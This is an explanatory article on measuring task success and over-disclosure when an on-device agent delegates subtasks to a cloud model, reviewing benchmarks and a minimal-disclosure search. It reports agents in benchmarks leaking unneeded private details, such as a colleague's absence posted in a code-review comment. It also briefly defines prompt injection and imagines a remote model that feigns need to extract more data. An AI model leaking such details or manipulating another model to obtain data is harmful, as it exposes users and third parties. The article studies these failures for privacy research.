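# Measuring task completion and over-disclosure when an agent delegates work to a remote model

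## How an agent delegates a task without showing everything

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task for its user, choosing steps and calling tools. In *AI'll get that* (2026), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), executive director William Malcolm suggests that personal agents could soon pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances. These tasks need personal information and often a stronger language model than a phone or laptop can run. The strongest models run on the servers of the companies that sell access to them, and those companies can read whatever the agent sends.

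One way to limit disclosure is to have a small, trusted model on the user's own device (the local model) choose what to send to a stronger model in the cloud (the remote model). The local model has access to everything, so when the answer comes back, it can finish the task with the details it held back. To protect the user and still get useful help, it must send the remote model enough information to work with but not much more.

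### One delegated call, step by step

*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's working state, the store of information it keeps about its user. Part of it is a profile of stable facts such as name, address, insurance and payment details. The rest is a history of earlier tasks: tool results, retrieved documents, past decisions and preferences the agent has inferred. The store grows with every task, so the agent can do more and more without repeating questions to the user.

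When a request arrives, the local model plans the work and does what it can. If some part is beyond it, such as a search for current information, it splits that part off as a subtask and writes a payload, the whole text sent in one call. Seeam and colleagues write this as P = Pack(r, τ, W), where r is the user's request, τ the delegated subtask and W the working state. W matters most for privacy because it can add facts to the payload that the user never typed into this request. The remote model receives nothing from the device except the payload. It returns a response, and the local model combines that response with the private details, takes the next action and stores the outcome in the working state.

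Many agents instead use the cloud model throughout a task, so it receives more context with every tool call. Delegation limits exposure to a few identifiable moments, and at each one a researcher can log exactly what left the device.

Suppose a user with a toothache asks the agent to book a dental appointment. The local model cannot search for dentists, so it delegates the search to a remote model. The remote model needs only a rough location and the type of service to return a list of practices. The user's exact details become useful only afterwards, on the device.

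| Detail in the working state or request | What the search for a provider needs | What the local model does with the exact detail |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | A city or neighbourhood | Ranks the practices by distance |
| Toothache | "Dental care" | Describes the reason for the visit, if the practice asks |
| Insurance number | Nothing | Fills in the booking form |
| Calendar | Nothing | Drops appointments that clash |
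| Earlier visits to dentists | Nothing | Applies the user's preferences |

A local model may still send the details in the left-hand column because it assembles the payload to complete the task, and any of them might plausibly help. The payload can also include information collected for an earlier task. Seeam and colleagues give the example of a user's free hours, collected to schedule a client meeting, that later appear in a request for a dinner reservation.

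It is unclear how often people overshare even without an agent's help. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) cites an earlier count by Ngong and colleagues, who found sensitive information irrelevant to the task in 2,849 of 11,305 filtered ChatGPT conversations, about one in four. Huang, Cao and Yang used a language model to score roughly 50,000 queries from another public collection and found such information in only 656, a little over 1%. The collections and filters differ, so neither number is a dependable base rate. Both count only what users typed themselves, and an agent can also disclose information from its working state.

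### The best answer for the least private information

*PAPILLON* (Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of the work on agents, called this idea privacy-conscious delegation. It defined the task for a system with two models, one trusted but weaker and the other untrusted but stronger. The system receives a user's query that contains private pieces of information p₁ to pₙ. It must produce the best response it can, using either model or both, while revealing as few of those pieces as possible to the untrusted model. The standard for a good response is a strong model's answer to the full query.

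Their own system had two parts, both running on the local model. A "prompt creator" wrote a new prompt for the remote model, and an "information aggregator" merged the remote answer with the original query into a final response. Whether delegating this way is worthwhile depends on how much the local model lacks. In their tests, a language model judged the small Llama-3.1-8B, working alone, at least as good as the reference answers on 81.5% of queries, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o-mini on the same unprotected queries. The gap was modest for writing and office tasks with 2024 models. In the dental example, the local model cannot search, so it relies on the remote model for the whole task.

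Siyan and colleagues limited the problem in two ways. They considered only single queries, with no earlier conversation or stored context. In 901 real queries about job applications, finances and quoted emails, they counted only explicit identifying details, such as the names of people and companies, as private. They acknowledged that a medical condition is just as private and harder to extract automatically. Later work has loosened both limits. Huang and colleagues ask whether the remote model needs each piece of text, whatever type of information it is, and Seeam and colleagues study the payload that an agent assembles from its working state.

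### What the provider is assumed to do

Most of this depends on what we assume about the remote provider. Seeam and colleagues use a standard assumption from computer security, the "honest-but-curious" adversary. The provider runs the subtask faithfully and returns a real answer, but it can read everything in the payload, along with the call's metadata, and may keep it. Anything that leaves the device therefore counts as disclosed, regardless of any company's retention policy. The assumption does not imply wrongdoing by any particular company.

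Several harms can follow just from the provider reading the payload. The provider could infer attributes that the user never stated, or link many calls into a profile. If it trains on the text, a future model could memorise it. Siyan and colleagues add the risk that someone breaks into the provider's servers. The payload can expose a user even if no single item looks sensitive. A neighbourhood, a night shift and a rare condition may each be harmless alone but together point to one person.

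Seeam and colleagues assume that the device, the local tools and the network connection are secure. They exclude attacks on the local model, including prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a text so that a model reading it will follow them. They also do not count what the task itself reveals. A provider that receives a search for dentists will learn that somebody wants a dentist, and no treatment of the payload can prevent that.

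The word "honest" also rules out a provider that cheats, for example by saying it cannot help without the exact address and waiting for the local model to supply it. Seeam and colleagues leave adversarial remote models to future work, so a low disclosure figure from their experiments holds for a provider that reads what it is sent but does not try to extract more.

### What can happen to the payload before it leaves

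Researchers compare several ways a local model can handle a payload. Sending it unchanged is the unprotected baseline. Redaction detects sensitive strings by type, such as names and phone numbers, and deletes or masks them. Rewriting has a model rephrase the whole payload so that it reveals less. With minimisation, the local model decides whether the task needs each item, and sends the needed items in the least specific form that suffices. Placeholder substitution replaces a value with a token that shows its role, such as BALANCE for a sum of money, and the local model restores the real value when the answer returns.

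### Where the idea of "only what the task needs" comes from

Minimisation takes its name from data protection law. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. An insurance number may be necessary for booking a visit but unnecessary for finding a dentist, so a list of sensitive data types cannot determine what is necessary. The data must also be "adequate", so providing too little to serve the purpose fails the test as well. The EU is amending the regulation, although the member states want to keep its definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, October 2026).

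The UK has the same rule, and its regulator, the ICO, has applied it to agents. According to *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The people the ICO consulted disagreed about what this means in practice. Many wanted users or organisations to choose in advance what an agent may see for a given purpose. Others preferred to give agents access to a wide range of information from the start, because context helps them perform better and personalise their results. The same disagreement arises when an agent delegates a task, because any detail it withholds might have been useful.

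Engineers have begun to define data minimization in a way they can compute. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) treats it as a search for the least revealing prompt that still gets a good enough answer.

A second idea, contextual integrity, comes from Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, not on whether the information is private or public in itself. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example that it is appropriate to tell a doctor about one's physical condition but not one's salary. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes.

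In Huang and colleagues' account of delegation, the user is the sender, the remote model is the recipient, and the transmission principle is task necessity, meaning that a detail should be sent if and only if the remote model needs it to help. In their example, a peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a Python script that renames files. Redaction by type either removes the allergy from both requests or leaves it in both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

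This is a narrow reading of the theory. Sharing what a task needs is usually appropriate, but not always. For example, a remote model may need to know about a friend's illness to draft a good letter, but sending that detail would break the friend's confidence. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, had already criticized research on language models for using contextual integrity without its fundamental tenets. The narrow reading suits measurement because an experimenter can test whether a task needed a detail far more easily than whether a social norm allowed sharing it. However, a good score on that test is evidence only about necessity and doesn't show whether the agent followed social norms.

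### The remote model is only one of the recipients

An agent also discloses information to recipients other than the remote model when it fills in forms, posts comments and writes to people. In the dental example, the practice needs the patient's name and probably the insurance number, neither of which the remote model's provider needs. Anyone measuring over-disclosure therefore has to specify the recipient before counting a disclosure as unnecessary. Seeam and colleagues treat disclosure to booking portals and merchants as a separate problem and do not study it.

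The best-known benchmark for agents, *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025), measures that other problem. It gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and the software platform GitLab. Each task came with a synthetic chat or email thread containing both what the agent needed and sensitive information it didn't need. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change, using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent correctly approved the change but mentioned the absence in its comment. An automatic check of the website's final state determines whether the agent completed the task, and a language model looks for leaks in each action.

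In the standard set-up, agents built on models of the time leaked private information in 12% to 46% of tasks. Models appeared to protect privacy better when asked whether a disclosure would be appropriate than when observed carrying out a task. A system prompt that made the agent reason about privacy before acting reduced leaks considerably, with little loss in task completion.

The *AGENTDAM* results don't bear directly on disclosure to a remote model, because the model behind the agent reads the whole thread before acting. An agent could get a perfect privacy score even after sending all of the user's mail to a cloud provider. As one defence, Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o, itself a cloud model, filter the user's data before the agent saw it. This was a sensible way to try to protect the data from websites, though it did not work well, but a user worried about the cloud provider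 would count the filtering itself as the leak.

*DelegateGuard*, a 2026 paper on delegated agent workflows, cites two benchmarks that instead look at leakage among several agents working together, AgentLeak (2026) and MAGPIE (2025). Neither their scores nor *AGENTDAM*'s measure what the payload discloses, even where they use the same word, "leakage".

Each delegated call needs two separate measurements, one of whether the task was done and one of what unnecessary information the payload disclosed. A local model can avoid all disclosure by sending nothing, but then the user with the toothache gets no list of dentists. If the model sends its whole working state, the user may get an excellent list, but the provider also sees the user's address, insurance number and calendar.

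## What counts as over-disclosure

A researcher who wants to measure unnecessary disclosure first needs a rule for deciding which parts of a payload were unnecessary. Seeam and colleagues compare each span of the payload, meaning any stretch of text that conveys something, with the subtask the local model is delegating. The payload over-discloses a span if either of these holds:

- The remote model needs no form of the span to carry out the subtask successfully.
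- The remote model needs some form of it, but the payload gives more detail than the subtask requires.

The definition refers to forms because the same fact can be sent at several levels of detail. For locations, Seeam and colleagues use region, city, neighbourhood and exact address, in increasing detail. For dates, they use month, week, range of days and exact date. A symptom might be sent as "health concern", "dental concern" or "tooth pain".

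### Three forms of over-disclosure

Seeam and colleagues describe three ways a payload can contain too much, all of which can occur in a search for a dentist. "Prior-task residue" is information left over from earlier work, such as the name of a clinic from last month's search for a dermatologist. "Task-irrelevant inclusion" covers details the subtask doesn't use, such as the user's date of birth or insurance number. "Excessive specificity" means sending a relevant fact too precisely, such as a full home address when the neighbourhood would be enough.

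Residue and irrelevant details break the same part of the definition, since the remote model needs neither in any form. Counting them separately still helps, because residue points to a fault in how the agent reuses its memory. An old fact isn't residue if it has a role in the current task, as an earlier visit does when the user asks for a different dentist from last time. Seeam and colleagues' system sends stored information only when the current request explicitly depends on it, for instance when the user asks to reuse or avoid an earlier choice, and not just because it is on the same topic.

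### Necessity instead of type

Redaction uses an older test, whether a string is personal data, which a program can apply without knowing what the task is. Seeam and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to order two cakes from Alice's Bakery. A filter that removes names would take out the bakery's name, which is needed for the order. The same filter would probably leave in the user's free hours, because no list of identifiers includes them.

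In the example from Huang and colleagues, the remote model needed information about the peanut allergy for snack advice but not for a file-renaming script. An evaluator therefore has to label each pair of fact and subtask, and can't label a collection of strings once and reuse the labels for every task.

To let a program score this, Huang and colleagues mark two sets of spans in every request: essential spans, which the task needs, and non-essential sensitive spans, which are private details it doesn't need. Sending a non-essential sensitive span is over-disclosure, and removing an essential one is over-removal. A researcher has to report both errors, because a method can avoid either one completely by ignoring the other.

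The split between essential and non-essential details comes from *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), which calls a query contextually private if it contains no non-essential sensitive details. This approach is narrower than Seeam and colleagues' definition because it leaves out text that is useless but harmless, though Huang and colleagues take a broad view of what is sensitive, and their list of 30 attributes includes favourite food and taste in films. It is also coarser because it doesn't record how much detail is enough. If an address is labelled essential, the label doesn't show whether the remote model needs the street or only the city.

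### How DelegateCI-Bench gets its labels

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, DelegateCI-Bench, with 3,167 requests divided in this way. They assembled it from three sources.

| Part | Requests | Where the text comes from | How the researchers divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,872 | A model writes each request around chosen facts | A program fixes the division before the text exists |
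| WildChat | 345 | Real users' messages to a chatbot | GPT-4o labels the finished text |
| Medical | 950 | Exam questions with private details added | GPT-4o picks out the facts that decide the known answer |

For the synthetic part, a program called the sampler draws a domain, a kind of task, the person the facts are about and a set of private attributes. It then uses a rule to decide which attributes are essential. For code generation, translation, summarising and information retrieval, none are. For personal advice, one or two attributes that suit the domain are essential. For letters, stories and poems, the name of the person addressed is always essential. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the list and writes a realistic message that contains every item.

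About 15% of the time, the sampler creates a case meant to expose methods that judge facts by their type. It may include two facts of the same type when only one matters to the task, such as the user's own medication but not a sister's. Or it may choose a task where a name looks like something to remove, but the message is addressed to that person.

GPT-4o then receives only the finished message and has to work out the division itself. A request with facts on both sides enters the benchmark only if GPT-4o puts at least 80% of each side's facts where the sampler put them. A fact counts as found if GPT-4o's wording includes at least half of the fact's content words, or optionally if the two are close enough in meaning by an automatic measure. Around 85% of the generated requests pass.

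The medical part tests over-removal. Its questions resemble those in medical licensing exams, where a symptom or a past illness often determines the answer. GPT-4o uses the worked solution to extract the decisive facts word for word, then adds invented personal details with no clinical relevance. A method that removes every medical fact will look very private on these questions but get many of them wrong.

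### What "correct by construction" guarantees

Huang and colleagues describe the synthetic labels as "correct by construction". The procedure guarantees that the researchers know which facts they asked for and which side of the division each was meant to be on. GPT-4o's check adds some assurance that the written message preserved that division. The WildChat queries are real, so their labels have neither safeguard and depend only on GPT-4o's judgement.

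The procedure doesn't guarantee that a remote model needs the facts labelled essential, or that it would do just as well without the others. Testing this would require running each task with and without the fact, as *Operationalizing Data Minimization* does. DelegateCI-Bench instead assigns labels using a rule about kinds of task, which can be wrong. If the search for a dentist counts as information retrieval, the sampler would treat no personal fact as essential, although the remote model can't find a nearby practice without a rough location. Translation is also a difficult case. Ngong and colleagues warn that their rewriting may not suit tasks that depend on exact content, such as translating a legal document.

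The filter also makes the benchmark easier than real life, because it drops requests on which GPT-4o and the sampler disagree, and those are likely to include the ones where people could disagree about what is necessary. Human labels could show how much this matters. Huang and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for results on human agreement, but it reports none. The prompt printed there for GPT-4o's check is for a different task, comparing an answer with a reference answer, so another team couldn't repeat the check from the paper.

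### Facts that help but are not required

Ngong and colleagues give the example of Jane, a single parent of two with newly diagnosed diabetes, who asks for affordable treatment options. They label "diabetes" as essential, and her name, her family situation and the word "affordable" as non-essential. Their rewritten request asks only for advice and treatment options for diabetes. The remote model can answer that, but it may recommend treatments Jane can't pay for. "Affordable" hints at her finances, but it is also part of what she asked for.

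Whether sending the word is over-disclosure depends on what counts as success. The remote model needs it if the list of treatments has to suit Jane, but not if any sound list will do. Researchers have set different standards for what to keep. A prompt in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) instructs a model to keep only "task-critical" information and drop "nice-to-have extras". Seeam and colleagues have their local model keep anything whose omission "would reduce the usefulness" of the search. Their own formal definition is stricter and requires that the subtask could not succeed without the fact.

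Two teams could therefore adopt the same definition, label the same payloads and report quite different amounts of over-disclosure. They can avoid this by writing down the success criterion before anyone labels a fact. Counting useful but unnecessary facts separately would also help readers see how much of a result depends on whether those facts are treated as over-disclosure.

### Facts that can replace each other

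Suppose the payload for the dentist search contains the user's home and work neighbourhoods, and a practice near either would do. The search still succeeds if the local model removes one neighbourhood, but fails if it removes both. Neither is necessary when tested alone, so under a literal reading of the definition both count as over-disclosure, and removing both leaves the search with no location. Labelling both as essential is also wrong, because a payload containing both would then pass even though one was enough.

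A task may need either of two details but not both, and a fixed list of essential spans can't express that. One fix is to call a payload minimal if removing or blurring anything more would make the task fail. A task can then have several minimal payloads, and the local model should choose the least sensitive. The search procedure in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* can handle tasks like this because it tests details one at a time and then in combination.

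Sensitivity also depends on how pieces of information combine, so Seeam and colleagues argue for judging the risk of the whole payload. But their formal definition classifies one span at a time.

### Facts the local model could apply afterwards

The remote model doesn't need the user's exact address to list dentists, because the local model can apply the address once the list comes back. The same reasoning applies to the addressee's name in a letter, which DelegateCI-Bench's sampler always treats as essential. The local model could send a typed placeholder and insert the real name when the draft returns, though the remote model might still need to know that the letter is to a friend.

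Even the need to disclose the peanut allergy becomes less clear. The remote model could suggest twenty snacks without knowing about the allergy, and the local model could remove the ones that contain peanuts. On a strict reading, disclosing the allergy was then unnecessary. But this works only if the local model reliably recognises which snacks contain peanuts, and a mistake could be dangerous.

Filtering afterwards also works only if the remote model returns enough results. If it returns five dentists and none accepts the user's insurance, the local model has no suitable dentist to suggest, and naming the insurer would have helped. A fact can therefore be necessary to disclose when the local model is weak or the list is short, and unnecessary otherwise. This makes a label of "essential" hard to interpret unless the researcher also states what the local model can do with the answer.

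### Facts the task needs but the user has forbidden

Sometimes the remote model needs a fact that the user has said not to send. *Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) studies this for requests sent to websites and separates limits on content from limits on transmission. "Send the question without my number" limits the content, so the request may be sent once the number is removed. "Do not send this request" limits transmission, so nothing may be sent, even if the system could make the text harmless.

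Their system allows, transforms or denies a request. It makes one decision from the user's instruction and another from the task and the website's privacy policy, then applies the stricter one. If the user has excluded a value that the task requires, the system moves that value from the list of things to keep to the list of things to protect, even though the task may fail as a result.

This override applies only to requests the user wrote. When an agent drafts the message, a model considers both the user's instruction and what the task needs, and only an instruction to send nothing at all still applies automatically. In delegation, the local model writes the payload, so a developer who borrowed this design would have to extend the override to the agent's drafts.

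Measurements should record whether a task needs a piece of information separately from whether the user permits sharing it. Ngong and colleagues offer a setting that lets users list types of information, such as allergies, that always count as non-essential. This would keep a peanut allergy on the device, as the user wished, but would also label it unnecessary for choosing snacks. With separate labels, sending the allergy is a violation because the user forbade it, and withholding it isn't over-removal. The researcher can still see why the task went badly.

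Instructions about what an agent may send can be ambiguous, as Yang and colleagues found when they checked their own test set. They had fixed the intended decision for each request and then had a model paraphrase the instructions. Of 200 requests meant as "do not send", human reviewers read 67 as permission to send a cleaned version and could not settle on a reading for another 20. An instruction such as "do not send my private details" could mean either "do not send the request" or "send it without those details". Rescoring the same saved outputs against the human labels raised their system's success rate from 91.4% to 96.5% and lowered that of a rival method, which read the full privacy policy, from 73.0% to 66.8%. DelegateCI-Bench runs a similar risk, since it also fixes labels first and has a model write the words. Its consistency check should catch some of the errors, although that check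 also relies on a model.

### A yes/no label for a matter of degree

Huang and colleagues concede that dividing a request into essential and non-essential spans oversimplifies the norms of contextual integrity, which come in degrees, depend on the recipient, role and purpose, and can change during a conversation. Their method doesn't model contested or ambiguous disclosures, or what happens if the recipient passes the information on.

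Contested cases are probably common. A survey of 677 people in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) found low agreement about how private a text is. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that human annotators disagree especially about omissions, which include over-removal. People may agree more on broad outlines. When Ngong and colleagues showed their labels to 24 participants, 90.5% agreed with most or all of them, although this doesn't show how many would have labeled a word like "affordable" the same way on their own.

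Using a model to label everything hides the disagreement without resolving it. *PrivacyAlign* points out that a benchmark with model-made labels grades agents against the labelling model's judgements, which may be biased in one direction. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three people and five language models which facts about a user should influence the answer to a given prompt, and the models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than the people did. The study concerned personalisation, where an irrelevant fact does little harm to privacy, so the gap may differ for disclosure. If it carries over, model-made labels class too many facts as essential and make over-disclosure look rarer than people would judge it to be.

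## Finding the least disclosure that still lets the task succeed

When people disagree about whether a task needs a detail, a researcher can test whether it does. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Jijie Zhou, Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li, October 2025) turns such tests into a search for the least disclosure that still lets the task succeed. Researchers can judge other methods against the prompt this search finds for a given remote model.

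### Privacy first, with a floor on usefulness

Take a text x that contains several sensitive spans. Each span gets one action, and a is the list of those actions. Write xₐ for the text after treatment, F for the remote model, and R for the local step that puts hidden values back into the answer. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to choose the list a that will:

maximise Priv(xₐ) subject to Util(R(F(xₐ), a)) ≥ γ

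Priv measures how private the treated text is, Util measures how useful the final answer is, and γ is the lowest usefulness the researcher will accept. Many earlier methods balance privacy against usefulness, or fix a privacy budget and get the best answer they can within it. This method instead rejects any version whose usefulness falls below γ, however private it is, and chooses the most private of the rest.

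Usefulness is a property of the restored answer, so hiding a friend's name from the remote model doesn't make a drafted letter less useful if R puts the name back before anyone judges it. But R only swaps strings and can't filter or rank results, so the search may count a fact as necessary to disclose even though a capable local model could have applied it afterwards.

### Redact, abstract or retain

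Each span gets one of three actions. "Retain" leaves it unchanged. "Abstract" replaces it with something less specific, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York. "Redact" replaces it with a label for its type, such as GEOLOCATION. Because R later swaps the label for the real value, redaction in this study works as a typed placeholder rather than a deletion. The remote model still learns from the label that the text mentions a place.

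GPT-4o finds spans that match a fixed list of types of personal information and writes one abstraction for each. The search finds the least disclosure only among these options. It can't hide anything GPT-4o missed, or use a neighbourhood or region if GPT-4o wrote only the city.

### How the search works

The first stage tests each span separately, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If the task fails whether the span is redacted or abstracted, the search freezes that span as "retain". If the task fails only when the span is redacted, the span starts the second stage as "abstract".

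The second stage starts with the most protective version the first stage allows. If that version fails, the search creates new versions, each of which relaxes one span by one step, from redact to abstract or from abstract to retain. It tests the most private untested version next and stops at the first one that passes. If nothing passes, it returns the original text.

Suppose a payload reads: "I'm Ana Silva. I live in Leith and work in Morningside. Find me a dentist near either." It has three spans and three possible actions for each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In the first stage, the remote model can manage without the name. It can also manage without Leith, because it still has Morningside, and without Morningside, because it still has Leith. Nothing is frozen, so all 27 combinations remain possible. The second stage might then go like this:

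| Test | Name | Home | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Fails, no location |
| 2 | "A woman" | Redacted | Redacted | Fails, no location |
| 3 | Redacted | "The north of Edinburgh" | Redacted | Passes |

The search stops after testing three of the 27 combinations, in addition to up to six tests in the first stage. Longer texts are harder because each extra span triples the number of combinations, so ten spans give 59,049.

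A real run can take much longer than this one. The conference slides by Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li show a travel request with six spans. Version 67, the one that passed, kept Yosemite National Park, made San Francisco and Houston less specific, and redacted California and both travel dates.

### Deciding which version is more private

Testing the most private version first requires some way to rank versions. Redacting a span is more private than abstracting it, but it's less obvious whether a text that reveals a city is more private than one that reveals an employer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to classify which of two versions of the same text is more private, or whether they are equally private. They trained it on 4,840 pairs labelled by a larger model.

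To check this privacy comparator, the researchers had at least five people judge each of 150 other pairs. The comparator agreed with the raters on 71% of all pairs, and on 89% of the 73 pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other. These figures imply that it agreed with them on only about 54% of the other 77 pairs, each of which had three possible answers. The raters gave no clear ranking for the comparator to learn on many pairs. The researchers also don't assume that preferences are consistent. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case there is no single most private version.

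### How much the models could do without

The researchers ran the search with nine remote models on four datasets. Two contained open-ended requests from real chats, 176 from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat. The other two contained multiple-choice questions, 108 medical ones from MedQA and 110 legal ones from CaseHOLD. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged whether the restored answer still covered everything the user needed, using the answer to the full prompt as a reference. For multiple-choice questions, the remote model had to choose the correct option in all five runs.

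| Remote model | Redacted, open-ended | Abstracted, open-ended | Retained, open-ended | Redacted, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
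| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Stronger models generally coped with more redaction, which helps delegation because people delegate to strong models. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since EXAONE Deep needed more disclosure than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest model may have needed the facts, or the unfamiliar labels may have confused it, and the search results are consistent with either explanation.

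The multiple-choice figures are probably too optimistic for harder work. The researchers kept a question only if all nine models answered the original correctly five times, so a later failure was likely due to the missing information. But this filter also left only questions easy enough for a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers note that the models may have seen some of the questions in training, and a model that remembers the answer doesn't need the patient's details.

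### A label of "necessary" can expire

The same detail can be necessary for Qwen2.5-0.5B and unnecessary for GPT-5. This is a problem for benchmarks like DelegateCI-Bench, which fix the essential facts once without naming a remote model. If the provider replaces its model, some of those facts may stop being necessary, and sending the same payload then becomes over-disclosure. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current models.

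Some of the answer does seem to carry over between models. On ShareGPT, the spans that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 could each do without had an overlap of 0.85 (the number redacted for both models divided by the number redacted for either). But two models that redacted spans at random, at the rates in the table, would overlap by about 0.73, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. For abstraction, the overlap was only 0.26, so the right level of detail appears to vary much more between models.

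Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested whether a minimal prompt for one model works on another, though they weren't studying privacy. They took a prompt with worked examples for turning programming instructions into logic and shortened it for each of six models, repeatedly deleting pieces as long as the output stayed the same. They then ran each model's shortened prompts on the other five. At the more deterministic of two settings, 22 of the 30 pairings gave usable output, and only eight matched the original output every time. The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst. A payload that is barely enough for one remote model may therefore fail when the provider switches models, so a developer might reasonably send slightly more than the minimum.

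### The judge defines the answer

The minimum also depends on what counts as success. GPT-4o judged the travel request above successful although the remote model never saw the name San Francisco. Restoring the name makes the itinerary look complete, but the remote model planned it from a vaguer description of the place, so a traveller might be less satisfied than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o was instructed to check whether the answer covers all the key points, not whether it is as good as the original.

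Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li checked GPT-4o against 75 people on 150 pairs of answers. Agreement was about 94% on pairs where all the raters agreed, but about 69% when they included pairs with only three-fifths agreement. They also tried a version in which the judge scored answers out of 10, with the original answer defined as a 10, and asked 90 people to compare the results with the originals:

| Lowest score allowed | No difference | Preferred the original | Preferred the answer to the treated prompt |
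|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.8% | 32.6% | 30.5% |
| 9 | 30.9% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| 8 | 28.1% | 44.1% | 27.8% |

Allowing a one-point drop made people noticeably more likely to prefer the original, which supports a strict threshold. However, the main results came from the pass/fail judge, and this test doesn't show that the judge's standard for a pass is as strict as a score of 10.

Repeated testing makes errors by the judge more serious. Suppose it wrongly passes 5% of inadequate answers, and the search tries 20 inadequate versions before reaching a good one. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes by mistake and ends the search early. The search would then overstate how much the local model can hide. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged each version only once. Alfageeh and colleagues accepted a shorter prompt only if it produced the same result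 again on a second run, a safeguard that takes little extra computation.

### Why an agent can't run the search live

To find the minimum disclosure for one payload, the search first sends the full text to the remote model to get a reference answer, then sends variants that reveal different parts of the text. Because the first step would give an honest-but-curious provider everything, the search is useful only for offline calibration, on invented details or on text that people have agreed to share. During real use, the local model has to select what to reveal by itself, as it does in the system built by Seeam and colleagues.

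Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li tested how well models could do this by asking eight of the nine to choose an action for each span in one pass, without trials. They left out the smallest model because it couldn't follow the required format. They compared the choices with the search results for GPT-5 and found that most of the choices disclosed more than necessary, including nearly all of those on the medical questions.

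The models tended to abstract spans even when redacting them would have worked. On ShareGPT, GPT-5 abstracted 55.7% of spans and redacted only 13.8%, although the search had found that it could still complete the tasks with most of them redacted. Mistral Small abstracted 97.1%.

The researchers suggest that models may not be able to identify what information they need. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The instructions printed in the paper leave out which model will answer and the fact that a later step will restore the hidden values. A model that isn't told about the restoration has good reason to predict that a label like NAME1 will spoil the answer. The researchers tried other wordings and concluded that the preference was internal to the models. That fits the ShareGPT results, but on MedQA, deleting one clause about preferring stronger protection raised GPT-5's redactions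 from 54.6% to 82.8%.

Later work offers some evidence that models lack this knowledge. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers, then checked by removing the suggestion. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Four smaller open models reached 0.85 to 0.90 after training on the results of these tests. This suggests that offline searches could provide good training data for a local model, as Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li propose. The local model's job is harder, though, because it must predict what a different model will need before that model has answered.

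Two recent systems train a local model without using the results of trials with the remote model as training labels. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to keep, remove or replace sensitive statements by copying a larger model's decisions, so it may also have copied the larger model's mistakes about what is necessary.

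*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same constrained problem for agents that read web pages. A local model scores how sensitive each page element is and how much the task needs it, and fixed thresholds then determine whether to remove, mask or keep the element. In tests, this preserved 95% of the elements labelled as critical and disclosed about a tenth as much irrelevant sensitive content as sending the whole page. Raising the necessity threshold above about 3 out of 10 quickly led to the loss of critical elements. But the "critical" labels came from the same annotation scheme as the training data, so the results show that the model learned the scheme, not that an agent could finish its tasks with what was left.

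Another option is to limit disclosure without trying to find the minimum. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to hide parts of an image before the image is sent to a cloud model, and does not claim that this gives the least disclosure possible.

### The first version that passes may not be the best

Some one-pass predictions hid more than the search result and still passed the same utility test, which was fairly common on open-ended requests. In these cases, the search had missed a more private version that worked, at least by its own measures. One likely reason is that the comparator wrongly ranked a revealing version ahead of a more private one. If both would pass, the search then returns the revealing one. Chance variation in the answers or in the judge's decisions could have the same effect.

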